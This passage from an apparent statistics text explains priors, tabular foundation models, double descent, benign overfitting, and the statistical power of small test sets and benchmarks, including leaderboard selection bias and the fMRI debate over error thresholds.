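The penalty can also come from a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing the data. Ridge regression is equivalent to assuming that the weights come from a bell curve centred on zero with variance r²/p. Ting (2026) writes in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* that stronger assumptions allow efficient learning from limited data but can reduce flexibility.

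A prior can also be centred on a better guess than zero. Suppose an earlier, larger study has estimated the 20 weights, and the squared differences between its estimates and the true weights add up to 0.05. Using those estimates unchanged gives an added error of 0.05. Shrinking the fitted weights towards them, with the best penalty of 400, reduces this to 0.046. That is far better than the 0.17 possible with the 41 cases alone, but nearly all the improvement comes from the earlier study. If that study had examined a different population, its weights would add their own bias.

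TabPFN, a neural network from the company Prior Labs, extends this idea from 20 weights to whole families of patterns. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that its developers trained the first version on millions of artificial datasets so that it would approximate Bayesian inference, the formal method for combining a prior with data. An analyst supplies a table of training cases and the new cases, and the network outputs predictions without further training or tuning. It has already learned from the artificial datasets how much to trust a small table.

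The approach works well on many small and medium-sized tables. *Beyond IID*, whose contributors include developers of TabPFN and of competing models, covers 142 datasets. Pretrained models clearly beat all the conventional ones on 50% of them and matched the best on another 20%. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared how well TabPFN-3 and CatBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, predicted which borrowers would default. TabPFN-3 did better on 13 of 14 datasets, but its relative advantage shrank by about 1.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in rows. This decline is expected, because a prior should become less useful as data accumulate.

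The gains on the smallest medical tables are less certain. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes dataset against 0.828 for XGBoost, another tree method, but both scores varied by more than 0.02 either way. On two sets of intensive-care records, MIMIC and eICU, TabPFN-3 scored 0.027 and 0.033 lower than XGBoost, several times the variation in the scores.

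*Beyond IID* found that pretrained models fall behind on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the model must predict for a hospital or country absent from the training data. This second weakness matters for small studies, which often recruit at a single site. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the newest version has narrowed the gap. On grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best conventional methods, although in some of these tests the company let the model see which group each case belonged to. On grouped tables of all sizes, tuned conventional neural networks still lead.

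The benchmark also excluded datasets with fewer than 100 training cases, and TabPFN-3.5 has a recommended limit of 6,000 features. A brain-imaging study with 34 people and 10,000 measurements per person falls outside both limits.

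## Models with more parameters than data points

Many large neural networks have far more parameters than training examples and fit every example exactly, yet they predict new cases well. This seems to contradict the calculations so far, which suggest that a model with as many weights as cases, and no penalty, must predict badly. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues showed that such networks can even learn random labels, so they are flexible enough to memorise noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists among the field's main questions how high-capacity models avoid the failures that naive measures of complexity predict.

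A model interpolates when it fits every training case exactly, including the noise. A model that interpolates noisy data always overfits, because its training error is zero while its error on new cases cannot fall below the noise variance σ². But the harm ranges from negligible to severe.

### Double descent

As a model grows while its dataset stays the same, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as the bias-variance trade-off predicts. The error peaks at about the size where the model can only just fit all the training data. Beyond that point it often falls again, a pattern called double descent. *What causes the test error?* (2020) credits the name to a 2019 paper by Belkin and colleagues, who had drawn attention to the pattern in neural networks and random forests a year earlier. Parts of the pattern are much older, and Nakkiran and colleagues trace work on the subject back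 to Trunk in 1979 and LeCun and colleagues in 1991.

Double descent also appears when the model stays the same and the dataset grows. In that case, more data can make predictions worse.

### A solvable case

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, by Hastie, Montanari, Rosset and Tibshirani, analyses linear regression with p independent features of variance 1, n cases, true weights whose squares add up to r², and noise of variance σ². When p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. Minimum-norm least squares picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train most neural networks, reaches the same solution if the weights start at zero.

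With γ = p/n, the added error in large samples is:

σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1

The first formula is the large-sample version of σ²p/(n − p − 1), the added error of ordinary least squares. It contains only variance and grows without limit as p approaches n.

Above γ = 1, the error has two terms. The first is lost signal. The cases determine the weights in only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the weights to zero in the rest. On average, these n directions hold a share n/p of the signal, so the model misses the remaining 1 − 1/γ. The second term is fitted noise. The model must reproduce n noise values exactly, but with more features it can do so with smaller weights, so this term shrinks as p grows.

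### An example in which more data hurt

Let p = 100, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, so the population signal-to-noise ratio is 4. Always predicting the average gives an added error of 4.

| Training cases | Lost signal | Fitted noise | Added error, minimum norm | Added error, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 3.24 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.56 |
| 75 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
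| 90 | 0.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 | 1.72 |
| 125 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.24 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Going from 50 cases to 90 triples the added error. A researcher would need about 133 cases to do as well as with 50, and between 75 and 125 cases the model predicts worse than the plain average. (These are large-sample values. With 100 normally distributed features, the exact average at 90 cases is 10.4.)

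The extra 40 cases contain information, but the fitting method uses them so badly that a researcher could get better predictions by discarding them. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains the effect as an unusual bias-variance trade-off, in which bias falls with more cases while variance rises. The analysis counts part of the lost signal as variance, because a different sample would cover different directions. With 50 cases, the added error of 3 consists of a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2.

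The effect also occurs in nonlinear models. In *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024), a study of neural networks that learn to reproduce their inputs, larger training sets sometimes led to worse results than smaller ones.

### Why the error peaks when n is close to p

With 99 cases and 100 features, the data carry no information about one direction in feature space, so a 100th case alone determines the weight in that direction. Its feature vector has a length of about 10, but nearly all of that length lies in directions the other cases already cover. Its component in the missing direction is a standard normal random number.

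When a linear model with 100 weights is fitted by least squares to 100 cases with independent standard normal features, the first 99 cases determine the weights in every direction but one. To fit the 100th outcome exactly, least squares takes the part of it that the other directions leave unexplained, including noise, and divides it by the 100th case's component in the remaining direction. In about 8% of samples that component lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the division magnifies the noise more than tenfold. With 50 cases, many exact solutions exist, and the smallest one has moderate weights. With 200 cases, every direction has been measured several times.

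Ridge regression prevents this division by a number close to zero. The variance of a ridge weight, σ²s/(s + λ)² in the notation of the previous section, is at most σ²/(4λ), however small s is. The best penalty, λ = σ²p/r², is 25 here, so the noise adds at most 0.01 in each of 100 directions, or 1 in total. This is why the ridge column of the table falls steadily without a peak.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, in this setting, more data never raise the expected error if the penalty is at least as large as the best one. They also proved that if a model uses random combinations of the features and the best penalty, enlarging it by adding more combinations never makes it worse. In their experiments, a tuned penalty removed the peak for some convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition.

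### When overfitting is benign

When all features are equally strong, ridge regression always predicts better than interpolation. Adding features makes the fitted noise harmless, but it also dilutes the signal until the model has learned almost nothing. Interpolation works well only when the features differ in strength.

Overfitting is benign if the model fits all the noise but the error this adds approaches zero as the sample grows. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) shows that this requires many directions in which the inputs vary little, so they matter little for prediction. Fitting the noise adds little error if its effect is spread across these directions.

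Suppose a dataset of 100 cases has five strong features of variance 1, which carry a signal of variance 1, and noise of variance 1. It also has 10,000 weak features, unrelated to the outcome, with a variance of 0.0005 each. The minimum-norm model can reproduce the noise in the training data by slightly adjusting each of the 10,000 weak weights. The adjustments are fitted to the training cases, so they add up to exactly the right amounts there. On a new case they mostly cancel, adding only about 0.01 to the mean squared error.

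The weak features also act on the strong weights like a ridge penalty equal to their total variance, 5, which is the best value here. Estimating the five strong weights then adds about 0.05 to the error, bringing the total added error to about 0.06. Ordinary least squares on the five strong features alone adds 0.05, but it requires knowing in advance which features matter. The model with 10,005 weights predicts almost as well without that knowledge, even though its training error is zero.

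*Shrinkage to Infinity* (Freeman, 2025) also describes how low-variance directions absorb noise and act as a built-in penalty. Hastie and colleagues trace the penalty argument to work by Webb and Bishop in the 1990s. They also analyse a case that may be closer to real measurements, in which every feature is a noisy reading of a few hidden quantities. Adding features then averages out the measurement noise, and the error keeps falling even after features outnumber data points.

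A neural network behaves much like these linear models when its weights barely move from their random starting values during training. Many networks, however, learn their own features, a process the formulas do not describe.

### When it is harmful

The example depends on a balance between strong and weak features. Liu and Xia restate the conditions from the 2019 theory. Relative to the number of cases (100 in the example), the strong directions must be few (5), the weak ones must be very numerous (10,000), and the total variance of all the features, divided by that of the strongest, must be small (10).

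Changing one number in the example is enough to break it:

- With 200 weak features instead of 10,000, the fitted noise adds an error of about 0.9 instead of 0.01, because it has too few directions to spread over.
- With a variance of 0.05 for each weak feature instead of 0.0005, the built-in penalty is 500. The model then keeps only a sixth of each strong weight and loses about 69% of the signal. For strongly uneven data, Freeman shows that multiplying all the fitted weights by a constant greater than 1 can reduce the error, the opposite of the usual advice to shrink them.

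The built-in penalty also explains a result that looks paradoxical. Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, study data in which one strong direction carries the signal. As that direction gets stronger, overfitting changes from tempered (the added error settles at a positive value as p/n grows) to catastrophic (the added error grows without limit), and only then to benign. "Catastrophic" overstates the problem, because the signal's variance grows too. When the strong direction's extra variance is p/n times that of an ordinary direction, the added error approaches a quarter of the signal's variance.

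Other failures do not depend on this balance. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) study functions that pass through every noisy data point while staying almost as smooth as possible. They prove that when the number of features is fixed, the added error stays above a positive constant however large the sample becomes, for a range of smoothness measures. A smooth function that passes through a wrong value is also wrong in a small neighbourhood around it. More data make each neighbourhood smaller but also create more of them, so the share of new cases that fall inside one does not shrink to zero.

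The harm from fitting noisy labels exactly can be moderate. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training case, so it fits the training labels exactly, including the wrong ones. Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that with enough data its error rate is at most twice the lowest possible rate. For example, if noise flips 10% of the labels, the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time and the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong 18% of the time.

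The conditions for benign overfitting are also fragile. Liu and Xia construct two sets of features that each allow benign overfitting but cause harmful overfitting when a model uses both. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that the outcome can differ greatly between normally distributed data and data with other distributions, at least for models that minimise something other than the sum of squared weights. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026), changing the measure of weight size takes a model from recovering the signal exactly to learning nothing useful, although it fits every training case perfectly throughout.

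### The role of the signal-to-noise ratio

When all features are equally strong, the minimum-norm model reduces error by r²/γ by learning part of the signal and increases it by σ²/(γ − 1) by fitting noise. It therefore beats the plain average only if the population signal-to-noise ratio, r²/σ², is greater than γ/(γ − 1), which is always more than 1. If the ratio is 1 or less, interpolation does not beat the average, however many features beyond n the model has. The 20-feature example in the earlier sections had a ratio of 0.25.

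A low ratio is less decisive when features are unequal. If the noise variance in the benign example were 4 instead of 1, the population ratio would also be 0.25, but the added error would be only about 0.22, well below the signal variance of 1. Liu and Xia argue more generally that the population ratio alone does not determine whether overfitting is benign.

### What this changes for small samples

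The number of parameters is a poor measure of flexibility. The model with 10,005 weights behaved like a five-feature regression with a mild penalty, and it predicted far better than the 20-feature least-squares model fitted to 41 cases. An analyst who rejects a model only because it has more parameters than cases may reject a good one.

Spare parameters can make the fitted noise harmless, but they add no information about the weights that matter. In the benign example at a population ratio of 0.25, with 34 cases instead of 100, least squares would have an added error of 0.71 against a signal variance of 1, even if the analyst knew the five strong features and fitted only those.

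A small sample also makes it hard to know which situation applies. Unlabelled cases, such as brain scans of people whose diagnosis is unknown, can help show in which directions the features vary most, and Nakkiran and colleagues suggest using them to design better penalties. But finding out whether the signal lies in those directions requires labelled cases, which are scarce.

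## False positives, missed effects and small test sets

The uncertainty of a fitted model's test result depends on the number of test cases, no matter how much data went into training.

### Accuracy as a count of correct answers

Suppose a finished classifier has a true accuracy a, meaning that it would be right on a share a of all the cases it could ever meet. On n new and independent cases, each answer is right with probability a, like the toss of a biased coin. The number of right answers then follows a binomial distribution:

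P(k right) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) × a^k × (1 − a)^(n − k)

If a model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy on n test cases has a mean of a and a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/n). For a true accuracy of 61%, the standard deviation is 4.9 percentage points with 100 test cases and 10.9 points with 20.

Researchers who claim that a classifier has learned something usually test it against chance, which is 50% accuracy when two groups are equally common. They calculate how often coin tosses would score at least as high, and accept the claim if that probability is at most 5%. The test is one-sided because only a score above chance supports the claim. The binomial distribution gives a cutoff of 59 right answers out of 100, which coin tosses reach in 4.4% of tests (they reach 58 in 6.7%). With 20 cases the cutoff is 15, which coin tosses reach in 2.1% of tests (they reach 14 in 5.8%).

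A type I error is declaring an effect that is absent, such as concluding that a classifier beats chance when it only guesses. A type II error is missing an effect that is present. Power is the probability of detecting a real effect, or one minus the type II error rate. The researcher sets the type I error rate by choosing the significance cutoff, but power also depends on the size of the effect and the number of cases.

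A classifier with a true accuracy of 61%, a figure from a large-dataset experiment covered in a later section, gets at least 59 of 100 test cases right about 70% of the time. With 20 test cases, it gets at least 15 right only about 15% of the time, so about six out of seven such studies would miss a real effect. Reaching the customary 80% power takes roughly 130 test cases.

These figures assume a finished model and independent test cases. Cross-validation breaks the assumption, because the models trained in different rounds share most of their training data. Ali and Olivetti, in *Classification-based Tests for Neuroimaging Data Analysis*, simulated datasets of 10 to 100 cases and found that, under cross-validation, the binomial test accepts useless classifiers more often than its nominal 5%. Because the test is too lax, it also misses fewer real effects. A permutation test is safer. It shuffles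 the labels many times and repeats the whole analysis each time to show what scores chance produces.

### Why significant results from small samples exaggerate

A classifier tested on 20 cases must score at least 75% to be significantly better than chance (50%). If its true accuracy is 61%, every significant result therefore overstates it. Significant scores average 78%, which is 28 points above chance when the true advantage is 11, an overstatement by a factor of 2.5. With 100 cases, significant scores average about 63.5%, and the factor falls to 1.2.

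A type M error (M for magnitude) is the average factor by which statistically significant results exaggerate the true effect. A type S error (S for sign) is a statistically significant result in the wrong direction. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin popularised both terms in a 2014 paper.

Wrong signs are rare when the effect is moderate but common when it is tiny. Suppose 52% of all users prefer chatbot B to chatbot A, and researchers ask 20 users. In a two-sided test, the result is significant if at least 15 users choose the same chatbot. This happens in only 4.5% of studies, and 30% of those wrongly favour A.

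The exaggeration grows when researchers search many measurements with a strict cutoff. Yarkoni (2011) describes a small brain-imaging study in which activity in half of the brain has a true correlation of 0.3 with some outcome. The study detects the effect in fewer than 2% of the voxels, and the measured correlation in those voxels averages about 0.75. This would happen in a study of 20 people with a cutoff of p < 0.001, where a sample correlation must exceed 0.68 to pass. The published result would be a small region with a very strong link to the outcome, although the true link is weak and spans half the brain.

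### Test sets for language models

Test sets with hundreds or thousands of cases can also be too small to detect small differences between models. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined this problem in language-processing research, where a new model often beats the previous best by a point or less.

Two models can be compared more precisely on the same test cases than on different ones, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. The usual method, McNemar's test, checks whether the disagreements favour one model more than coin tosses would. If a new model is truly 2 points better than an old one and the two agree on 90% of 500 test cases, the new model alone is right on about 30 cases and the old one alone on about 20. The standard deviation of that difference of 10 is about 7, so chance can easily hide it. Power is about 25%,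 and a significant result exaggerates the improvement by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 cases, power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1. Power would also be adequate with 500 cases if the models agreed on 97.5% of them, because fewer chance disagreements would obscure the difference.

They then estimated the smallest improvement detectable with 80% power on each test set in GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks. For five of the tasks, the table compares these estimates with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new best result, both in percentage points.

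| Task | Test cases | Smallest detectable improvement | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The typical claimed improvement was too small to detect reliably on the three smallest test sets, but large enough on the other tasks. Most of the papers reported no significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant, but both estimates depend on predictions of how often the models agreed.

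Studies in which people rate a model's output were even less able to detect real differences. Card and colleagues collected such comparisons from a 2019 conference and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming typical variation between raters.

Differences between models get harder to detect as the models improve, because better models differ less often and more subtly. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a calculation by Wei and Jia that detecting a 1-point difference on a 100-point scale in machine translation would take 10,000 perfect human judgments.

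Some later benchmarks report the smallest difference between models that they can detect. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models, calculates this for each benchmark by multiplying the standard deviation of the difference between two models' scores by 2.8 and dividing by the square root of the number of questions. The result ranges from 0.008 on the PatientInstruct benchmark to 0.087 on N2C2, so a gap that is convincing on PatientInstruct could be noise on N2C2.

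Detecting changes in the rate of rare events takes especially large samples. Developers test language models for safety with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the statistical power of eight such test suites to detect a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% in an old model to 0.5% in a new one. Power ranged from 14.9% with 250 prompts to 59.3% with 2,100, and reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. Setting an upper limit on one model's rate takes fewer prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 299 independent prompts, the binomial formula gives 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%.

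### Picking the best of many results

The calculations so far concern one classifier and one test, but over-hyping involves many. The largest of 40 independent draws from a bell curve averages 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 test cases, a chance-level score has a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of 40 classifiers that only guess would score about 61% on average. With 20 cases, the standard deviation is 11 points and the best score averages about 74%. On 100 cases, the best of 40 useless classifiers would therefore score about the same as the classifier above whose true accuracy is 61%.

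The number of attempts matters less than the number of cases, as in the search among noise features. With 1,000 useless classifiers instead of 40, the best score on 100 cases would average about 66%.

At least one of the 40 useless classifiers would pass the usual 5% test in 84% of such searches with 100 cases, and in 57% with 20. The figure for 20 cases is lower because the cutoff of 15 makes the test stricter than 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the cutoffs to 66 out of 100 and 18 out of 20. The classifier with a true accuracy of 61% reaches the first only 18% of the time and the second only 0.5% of the time.

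In practice, the attempts are rarely independent. An analyst who changes one filter setting and reruns the analysis will get mostly the same answers. If every pair of scores has a correlation ρ, the scores share part of their random error, and only the unshared part can make one score higher than the others. This multiplies the average inflation by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75 the inflation halves, so the best of 40 useless classifiers averages about 55% accuracy on 100 cases and 62% on 20.

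Choosing the model with the best test score also inflates that score, even if the test data played no part in training. In *Predicting recovery following stroke*, White and colleagues compared ten models on a single lock box. They acknowledge this inflation but expect it to be small with only ten models. The lock box held a fifth of the 758 patients, about 152, so an accuracy near 85% has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If the ten models were equally good and independent, the best one's accuracy would be inflated by about 4.5 points. The actual inflation must be lower, because the models were tested on the same patients and shared much of their input. But the ten accuracies all lay between 81.8% and 86.6%, so even a modest inflation matters for deciding which model is best.

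Chance also inflates the top scores on public leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation on 14 benchmarks for language models at 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. Their method repeatedly draws a random subset of the tasks, ranks all the models again, and measures how far the winner's score on the subset exceeds its score on the full benchmark. It keeps every model's result on each task it draws, which preserves the correlations between models. They then scale the measured inflation to the size of the full benchmark, since the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

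On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the two models tied for first among 173 scored 79.2%. Correcting for the winner's inflation lowers that to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the leading 13 models. If those models were equally good and their scores independent, the winner's inflation would be about 3 points, so correlation between the scores and real differences between the models probably remove much of it.

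In a test that ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the top model's score across benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73.

### Strict and lenient cutoffs

Raising a cutoff reduces false positives but misses more real effects. The table gives both error rates for three cutoffs at each sample size. The lowest cutoff minimises the sum of the two rates, the middle one is the usual 5% test, and the highest applies the Bonferroni correction for 40 tests.

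| Test cases | Right answers required | Type I error rate | Type II error rate if true accuracy is 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 25% | 37% |
| 20 | 15 | 2% | 85% |
| 20 | 18 | 0.02% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 56 | 14% | 13% |
| 100 | 59 | 4% | 30% |
| 100 | 66 | 0.09% | 82% |

Most researchers consider a false positive worse than a missed effect. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* traces this view to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who wrote in 1925 that small effects would go unnoticed in small datasets and that lowering the standard of significance would not solve the problem.

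Lieberman and Cunningham (2009), in *Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI research*, argued that brain imaging researchers had taken this preference too far. They wrote that strict thresholds increase the number of missed effects, favour research on large effects and on sensory and motor processes over more complex thoughts and feelings, and leave gaps in later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They argued that false positives would do less lasting damage, because false positives "are self-erasing" when other researchers fail to replicate them. Lieberman and Cunningham recommended accepting a result at p < 0.005 if it covered at least ten adjacent voxels.

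Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009) took the opposite view in the same issue of the journal, arguing in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging* that a false positive can survive in the literature for years because failed replications are hard to publish. Miller had looked for differences in brain activity between true and false memories, but dropped the study when its results did not survive correction for the number of tests. Another team published uncorrected results on the same question, and a series of later studies found different patterns that were hard to replicate. Bennett and Miller had also scanned a dead salmon and found "active" clusters in its brain, which disappeared after correction.

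In their simulation, 2,500 of the 10,000 pixels in a noisy image contained a signal. An uncorrected test at the 5% level found 80% of the signal, but it should also flag about 375 of the 7,500 empty pixels. The Bonferroni correction removed the false positives but found only 16% of the signal. Controlling the false discovery rate (the share of declared effects that are false) at 5% found 54%. An analyst who can tolerate a few false positives among many true ones therefore doesn't have to choose between Bonferroni and no correction.

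Later evidence undermined the specific threshold that Lieberman and Cunningham recommended. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* (Yeung, 2024) describes a simulation in which even a stricter threshold, p < 0.001 with ten voxels, gave a 60 to 90% chance of at least one false positive somewhere in the brain with most common software. Yeung also examined 225 papers from 2019 to 2022 that cited the 2009 article. 152 of them cited it to justify their threshold, but only 30 used a threshold that it recommended, and none of those that relied on a cluster size matched the article's threshold, voxel size and image smoothing all at once.

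The complaint about missed effects is still sound, as the table of cutoffs shows. Cunningham and Koscik (2017), in *Balancing Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI*, later proposed raising power a different way, by dividing the analysis into compartments. In their simulations, this raised power in the regions for which researchers had a hypothesis, without raising the false-positive rate.

### How far the analogy with bias and variance goes

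White and colleagues call the trade-off between type I and type II errors the "twin" of the bias-variance dilemma. A looser significance cutoff, like a more flexible model, picks up more of the real patterns in the data but also more noise. Sometimes the cutoff itself sets how flexible the model is. In David Freedman's simulation with 50 noise features, the 25% significance level determined how many features entered the regression.

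More data eases both trade-offs. Increasing the test set from 20 cases to 100 lowers the smallest possible sum of the two error rates in the table from 62% to 27%. Similarly, the best polynomial for the sine wave predicted better with 100 points than with 10.

The analogy with bias and variance weakens when the errors are added up. Squared bias and variance always add with equal weight to the error a model makes in a single situation, whereas type I and type II errors occur in different situations. A researcher can make a type I error only if the classifier is guessing, and a type II error only if it has real skill. To find the best cutoff, the researcher must therefore specify how likely each case is and how serious each mistake would be.

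*Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024) reviews methods that minimise a weighted sum of the rates of false positives (type I errors) and missed effects (type II errors). Each weight reflects how serious the error is, the probability of the state in which it can occur (no effect for a false positive, a real effect for a missed one), or both. In one example, a trial of a drug for restless legs has 64 patients in each group. If a false positive weighs three times as much as a missed effect, the best type I and type II error rates are 3.6% and 15.3%. With 78 patients per group, they fall to 2.8% and 11.3%.

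These weights help explain the dispute over brain imaging. Lieberman and Cunningham expected replication to correct false positives easily, which implies giving them a low weight. Bennett and colleagues thought false positives were harmful because they are hard to correct. No calculation from the scans alone can settle that disagreement. The best flexibility for a model, by contrast, depends only on the true pattern, the noise and the number of cases.

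More data also reduce different errors in training and testing. More training cases reduce the variance of a fixed model, which comes from fitting noise, but not its bias. With the significance level fixed at 5%, more test cases reduce missed effects but not the rate of false positives, which come from noise. To reduce both kinds of error, a researcher must also adjust the model's flexibility or the significance level.

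Missing a real effect can even improve predictions. In the sine-wave example with 100 points, a test that chose the cubic over the degree-5 polynomial would make a type II error but still pick the better predictor. Including an effect improves predictions only if the effect is larger than the error in estimating it.

Flexibility does not always lead to false positives. Ali and Olivetti compared classifiers with more and fewer hyperparameters, choosing the settings by nested cross-validation. The classifiers with more hyperparameters missed more real effects and had slightly fewer false positives, which they attribute to the extra variance from tuning more settings on the same data.

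## Experiments on data with no signal in them

The calculation for the best of 40 useless classifiers assumed that they guess independently on independent cases. In a real analysis, the settings overlap, the measurements partly repeat one another, and the analyst may choose features as well as classifiers. Researchers can measure the inflation in such an analysis directly by running it on data with no signal. They either replace the measurements with random numbers or shuffle the labels. No classifier can then do better than guessing on new cases. If the analysis still scores above chance on average, it has fitted noise, and the excess is its bias.

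Bias can be seen only in the average over many repetitions, because a single high score can occur by chance. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites experiments by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached accuracies as high as 70% on small datasets with uninformative labels. A classifier that guesses on 40 test cases scores 70% or more about once in 120 tries, so a few such results among hundreds are expected by chance.

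These experiments can show that a procedure is biased, and by how much under the simulated conditions, but not how many published studies used the procedure or reached a wrong conclusion because of it. The bias may also be smaller when the data contain a signal.

### Choosing among 40 classifiers

Hosseini and colleagues used real recordings to make the noise realistic. Scalp electrodes had recorded the brain activity of 24 people while they watched rapid streams of letters and looked for one or two digits. The classifier had to tell from each trial's recording whether the trial had contained one digit or two. The researchers shuffled these labels within each person, which made the task impossible.

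They trained a classifier on the recordings from one moment of the trial, tested it at every moment, and repeated this for each training moment. This gives a map of scores, which neuroscientists use to judge whether the brain holds a memory in a stable form. Each score was an AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the classifier ranks a random two-digit trial above a random one-digit trial, so guessing gives 0.5. To score a setting, they averaged the maps of all the people, then averaged the AUC over the resulting map.

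In each of the simulation's 1,000 runs, the researchers reshuffled the labels and randomly split the 24 people into a tuning half and a lock box. On the tuning half, they used 5-fold cross-validation to score four types of classifier at ten penalty strengths each, and kept the best of the 40 settings. They then trained and scored that setting afresh on the 12 people in the lock box.

The winning settings averaged 0.516 in the tuning half and 0.500 in the lock box. Settings picked at random also scored about 0.500 in the lock box, so winning in the tuning half did not predict how well a setting would do on other people.

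The inflation of 0.016 is less than 40 independent settings would produce. The best of 40 independent scores would exceed the average by 2.16 standard deviations, or 0.03, since the lock box scores had a standard deviation of about 0.014. By the formula in the previous section, an inflation of 0.016 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the settings' scores, which is plausible for 40 variations on one analysis of the same 12 people.

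The excess of 0.016 is an average over a whole map, and parts of the map can look much better. In one run, which the researchers picked by hand as an illustration, the tuning half showed statistically significant clusters of above-chance scores long after the digits had appeared. In a real study, that would suggest that the brain was keeping the digits in memory. The same setting produced no significant cluster in the lock box. The supplement by Hosseini and colleagues shows nine more runs, picked at random, and three of them had significant clusters in the tuning half. Without any selection, the test should find a significant cluster in about 5% of runs. Three in nine is well above that, though nine runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

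The problem also occurs outside brain recordings. In 2009, Boulesteix and Strobl shuffled the labels in data from patients with colon or prostate cancer and found that choosing a classification method after seeing its cross-validated results could introduce a severe bias.

### Why the simplest classifiers won most often

The four types of classifier did not win equally often. Linear discriminant analysis uses the means and shared spread of two groups to place a straight boundary between them. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between the groups, and a function called a kernel determines whether that boundary is straight or curved.

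| Classifier | Runs won, out of 1,000 | Median gap between tuning half and lock box |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 350 | 0.018 |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 329 | 0.015 |
| Support vector machine, quadratic kernel | 189 | 0.013 |
| Support vector machine, radial kernel | 132 | 0.013 |

The two types of classifier with straight boundaries won 679 runs, about twice as many as the two with curved boundaries. Among the support vector machines, strongly penalised versions also won more often than weakly penalised ones. Both results seem odd, because rigid models and strong penalties usually protect against fitting noise.

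To find out why, Hosseini and colleagues ran all 40 settings on all 24 people 1,000 times, producing 40,000 maps. The median score was about the same for every setting, but the scores of simple, strongly penalised classifiers varied more from one shuffle to the next. A setting whose scores vary more is more likely to have the highest or the lowest score of the 40. The simple classifiers came last about twice as often as the others.

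Even a small difference in spread makes the more variable settings more likely to have the best score. Suppose that 40 settings have independent scores with the same average, but the standard deviation is 20% larger for 20 of them. One of those 20 will then have the best score about 68% of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues do not say why simple classifiers vary more, and they call the analysis exploratory. A likely reason is that the score averages a whole map. A flexible classifier fits the noise at each moment separately, so scores that are high or low by chance largely cancel out in the average. A simple classifier learns nearly the same boundary at neighbouring moments, so a chance high or low score extends over more of the map. If so, simple classifiers might not have the same advantage in an analysis that produces a single score instead of a map.

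Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that low variance in the score used for selection is at least as important as lack of bias, because variance allows the selection to overfit. A penalty makes the weights less sensitive to noise in the training data, but it doesn't necessarily make the cross-validation score less sensitive to noise. An analyst who chooses by comparing 40 of these scores can therefore still overfit.

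### A search over feature weights

In another simulation on the same shuffled recordings, Hosseini and colleagues went beyond trying 40 settings once and let a program improve one analysis over 400 rounds. For each trial, they reduced the recording from the quarter of a second after the first digit to 64 numbers, each measuring the strength of one frequency across the whole scalp. A support vector machine then used these numbers to classify trials as one-digit or two-digit.

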